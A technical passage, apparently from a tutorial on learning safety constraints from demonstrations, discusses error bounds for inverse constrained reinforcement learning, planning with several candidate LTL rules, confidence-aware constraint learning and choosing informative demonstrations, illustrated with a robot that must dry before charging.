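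A policy can also break the true rule because training went badly, even if the formula is right. Manganaris and colleagues gave their agents the correct formula, and 75.4% of test runs satisfied the whole task on the tasks that included a safety rule. The remaining runs include some that were safe but did not reach the goal, so their share is not a violation rate. When they replaced their safety estimate with the usual sum of costs, the success rate fell to 4.6%.

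Averages like these can hide large differences between training runs. In one task, a simulated point had to avoid an obstacle until it reached its first goal, after which the obstacle no longer mattered. Like the drying rule, this rule needs memory. Success averaged 60% over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 54.8 points, which is what we would see if three seeds always succeeded and two never did.

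An engineer can tell the two sources of error apart in simulation by running the automata for the learned rule and the true rule on the same test runs. Suppose that out of 1,000 runs, 20 touch lava and 290 others charge while wet. The violation rate is 2% under the learned rule, "never lava", and 31% under the true rule, which also forbids charging while wet. Longer training or a smaller budget could remove the 20 lava runs, but the other 290 will remain until someone corrects the rule.

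### What the error bounds cover

Published guarantees for learned constraints mostly concern errors from limited data. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue and colleagues trace such errors from the data to the learned cost and from there to a policy's total cost. Write k for a cost that explains the expert's behaviour, k̂ for its estimate, and P and P̂ for the true and estimated transition probabilities. A is the advantage of each action, meaning how much more reward it earns than the expert's own choice, and Â is its estimate. For every such k they prove that there is an estimate k̂ with

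$$|k - \hat k| \;\le\; \gamma\,\big|(P-\hat P)\,V^k\big| \;+\; \big|A-\hat A\big|\,\zeta ,$$

where V^k is the expert's expected future cost and ζ sets the scale of the cost. The first term comes from errors about the dynamics. The second comes from errors about how tempting each action was, which depend on both the dynamics and the expert's policy. The error in a policy's total discounted cost is then at most

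$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}\,|k(s,a)-\hat k(s,a)| .$$

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 per step can grow to 0.1 over a run.

They also bound how many samples are enough to bring the error in total cost below ε. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number for their basic exploration method grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where |S| and |A| here count the states and actions. The factor σ itself grows with 1/(1 − γ)², so moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the bound more than a millionfold. It also grows as the smallest nonzero advantage shrinks. When forbidden actions are only slightly better than the expert's, the learner needs far more data. A second method explores only with policies that could still be optimal, which can lower the bound, and it learned fastest of the six strategies they compared on four grid worlds.

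The guarantees need finite sets of states and actions, a known reward and an expert who follows the best policy within the budget. If the budget is above zero, the expert's policy must also be deterministic. The learner itself explores the environment and must be able to see what the expert would do in every state it visits.

If the automaton's states and edges are known, the product process is a finite decision problem, and the theorems' bounds apply to it with 768 state–action pairs instead of 256. The bounds do not apply when the learner must also infer the automaton. A wrong edge can change the cost of a step from 1 to 0, so with γ = 0.99 the bound on total cost is 100. This bound is uninformative because a run can enter Violated only once and so costs at most 1.

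A more basic limit is that the constraint Yue and colleagues try to learn leaves out any ban that never affected the expert's best route, so in two of their four grid worlds the learned constraint never fully matched the true one. On the robot's demonstration grid, a learner could meet their accuracy criterion perfectly and still omit the drying rule. The bounds do not cover a change of grid, and Yue and colleagues leave transfer to future work.

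### Planning with several candidate rules

Several rules usually fit the demonstrations, and an engineer does not have to bet on one. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, train a robot on a belief, which gives each of several LTL formulas a probability of being the true one. They compare four ways to turn a belief into a goal:

- **Most likely:** obey the single most probable formula.
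- **Maximum coverage:** obey as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- **Minimum regret:** score +1 for each formula obeyed and −1 for each one broken, weighted by probability.
- **Chance constrained:** drop the least likely formulas, up to a total probability of δ, then score the rest in the same way.

In one example, one formula has probability 0.7 and tells the agent to avoid one place and visit another. The second has probability 0.3 and adds that the agent must visit a third place first. Under minimum regret, a run that obeys both scores 1, and a run that obeys only the looser formula scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The agent therefore follows the order, although it is probably not required. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a robot unsure between two formulas for setting a table does best to place the plate, then the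 bowl, and leave the fork alone.

Shah and colleagues plan for a whole belief by combining the automata of all the formulas and keeping only the combinations that a run can reach. In the small example, 5 of 12 combinations remain.

They then tested the criteria on the dinner-table task, which requires placing the plates and bowl in a certain order. From 30 demonstrations, the learner had assigned probabilities to 25 formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most likely. They trained policies for three of the criteria, using two values of δ, and ran each policy 20,000 times in simulation.

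| Criterion | Formulas used | Automaton states | Runs that broke the true rule | Different orders of placing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering requirements, and half the runs under it broke the true rule. Adding two more formulas removed almost all of these violations and less than doubled the number of automaton states. None of the three was the true formula, which ranked fourth. So a set of likely formulas can prevent violations without including the true one, as long as one of them has the missing requirement.

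Planning with all 25 formulas gave the fewest violations, but the product process had 774,400 states, and the robot used less than a third of the 6,720 valid orders. Using fewer orders does little harm when setting a dinner table, because any valid order is as good as another, but on the robot's grid extra caution reduces the reward.

Suppose the learner gives the drying rule a probability of 30%, and each run has a cost equal to the total probability of the rules it breaks. If the robot gets wet in 30% of runs, always charging while wet would have an expected cost of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. To stay within a budget of 0.01, the robot has to go through the mat in at least eight of every nine wet runs.

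However, the learner in the example would not assign the drying rule a probability of 30%. The demonstrations provided no evidence for or against the rule, so its probability is still the prior. The drying clause adds 10.8 bits to the description, which makes that probability about 1 in 1,800. The expected cost of always charging while wet is then about 0.0002, well within the budget, and the true violation rate is 30% again. A prior that favours safety rules would help, but it would also give more weight to spurious bans such as "never carpet".

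Counting formulas instead of weighing them by probability can favor unlikely ones. In another of their examples, two formulas with a combined probability of 0.2 conflict with a third whose probability is 0.8. Maximum coverage satisfies the two unlikely formulas instead of the likely one. The same error could occur if a learner lists several variants of one wrong rule and they outnumber the right one.

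### Obeying every rule that still fits

The most cautious approach is to satisfy all the candidate rules. If the true rule is one of them, every trace that satisfies them all also satisfies the true rule, so the permissive gap is empty and the budget alone limits the risk.

The price depends on how many candidates there are. Take the demonstrations "c" and "w d c" again, with plain floor left out, and consider all safety automata with at most three states. The first two rules below came up earlier, and the third fits as well:

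- A dry robot may charge or get wet, and a wet robot may only go to a mat.
- The robot may step on water as often as it likes, then go to a mat or a charger, and after that only charge.
- The robot may cross water and mats freely, but must stop for good after one step on a charger.

Only the two demonstrations and their prefixes obey all three rules. A robot that followed every three-state rule that fits the demonstrations could only repeat what it had seen.

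An engineer can avoid this by having the policy obey only the most probable candidates, as in the chance-constrained criterion. Suppose the probabilities are accurate and the omitted candidates have a total probability of at most δ. Then the true rule is among those obeyed with probability at least 1 − δ, and in that case the risk of breaking it is at most b. Otherwise the risk could be as high as 1, so the overall risk is at most b + δ. Accurate probabilities are a strong assumption, and a prior chosen for simplicity can violate it, as the 1-in-1,800 belief shows.

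### Setting a level of confidence

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (CA-ICRL) builds caution into the constraint by letting the user choose λ, the desired confidence that the constraint is strict enough.

CA-ICRL estimates the share of people who would call a run safe, and represents the uncertainty in that share with a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown proportions. A neural network compares the run with every expert run and produces fractional counts for and against its being safe, which determine the distribution. CA-ICRL then uses a low value that the true share exceeds with probability λ, whereas other Bayesian methods use the distribution's average.

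If a run resembles two expert runs and there is no evidence against it, the distribution has an average of 0.75, but the method scores the run at 0.46 at 90% confidence. If the run resembles 29 expert runs instead, the average is 0.97 and the score is 0.93. A run that resembles few expert runs therefore looks unsafe, and more demonstrations loosen the constraint.

On a simulated walking robot with 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90% lowered both violations and reward. The method can also indicate whether there are enough demonstrations. If the best policy at the chosen confidence earns too little reward, the user can collect more demonstrations. At 80% confidence, the number required rose as the target reward increased from 1,000 to 2,000.

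The experiments take 70% confidence to mean that at most 30% of runs will break the true constraint. That is reasonable as an average, by the same argument that gave b + δ, if the confidence level is accurate. But an engineer deploys only one constraint, and if it is too loose, the policy trained under it could break the true constraint on every run. The confidence level was also not always accurate, since violations stayed above 30% on a simulated pendulum where every method did badly.

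The method is slow because it compares each of the policy's runs with each expert run. The simulated-robot experiments took an average of 80 hours on a machine with two graphics processors, and the highway-driving experiments took 95. The method also needs a simulator for training. Zhang and colleagues object that methods of this type still have to collect new data by exploring, which can be unsafe outside a simulator. The paper lists as a limitation that the policy is not guaranteed to satisfy the true constraint.

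### Asking for the demonstration that matters

Caution protects the robot from a rule the learner is unsure about, and a well-chosen demonstration can settle the question. The method of Qiu and colleagues picks the start and goal of each new demonstration so that the expert's path will show where an obstacle's edge is:

1. Use the KKT conditions to find the points where existing demonstrations press against a hidden obstacle, and the direction in which its edge faces there.
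2. Fit a Gaussian process to these points. This statistical model gives an estimate of the constraint everywhere, along with a measure of uncertainty.
3. Draw several plausible obstacles from the model, and on the edge of each one find the point where the uncertainty is greatest.
4. Choose a start and a goal on opposite sides of that point, as close to it as seems safe, so that the shortest path between them is likely to touch the obstacle there.
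5. Ask the expert for a demonstration from that start to that goal, add it to the data, and repeat.

In step 4 they try two placements, because a path presses against an edge that curves outward from the side and against one that curves inward from the front. They compared the method with one that picks starts and goals at random, and tested both on random points in the space. The counts below are calculated from their reported accuracies.

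| Simulated robot | Points tested | Misclassified, chosen demonstrations | Misclassified, random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first obstacle | 2,500 | 1 | 53 |
| Wheeled robot, second obstacle | 2,500 | 0 | 22 |
| Wheeled robot, third obstacle | 2,500 | 11 | 127 |
| Quadcopter | 27,000 | about 220 | about 1,560 |

These are large improvements, but the test points are spread over the whole space, and the errors that random demonstrations left were mostly near the edges of obstacles. A policy that takes short paths spends much of its time near those edges, so the rule could misclassify a much larger share of the points the policy visits than of the test points. The accuracy figures therefore understate both the value of choosing demonstrations well and the danger of the remaining errors.

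The method needs known dynamics, a known cost and an expert who can demonstrate on request. It also proposes starts and goals with an estimated probability of only 0.55 of being safe, and in one of the two placements it accepts 0.3 for the start. A person would have to check the proposed starts and goals before using them with a real robot.

Qiu and colleagues learn obstacles, which need no memory, but the same idea applies to automata. The expert can demonstrate on the new grid, since no number of demonstrations on the original grid would justify adding the drying rule. With β = 1, a wet expert who was free to charge without drying would take the direct route 88% of the time, so each wet run that goes through the mat gives about 3.1 bits of evidence for the rule. Only 30% of runs get wet, so it takes about twelve demonstrations on average to justify the 10.8 bits that the clause adds. If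 the learner can request that the robot start in the water, four are enough.

However, the learner can ask for a demonstration that starts wet only if it already considers the drying rule possible. An engineer who doesn't know what the learned rule lacks can still ask for demonstrations on the grid where the robot will work. If the expert takes a longer route than the learned rule requires, the engineer can examine that detour for a missing constraint.
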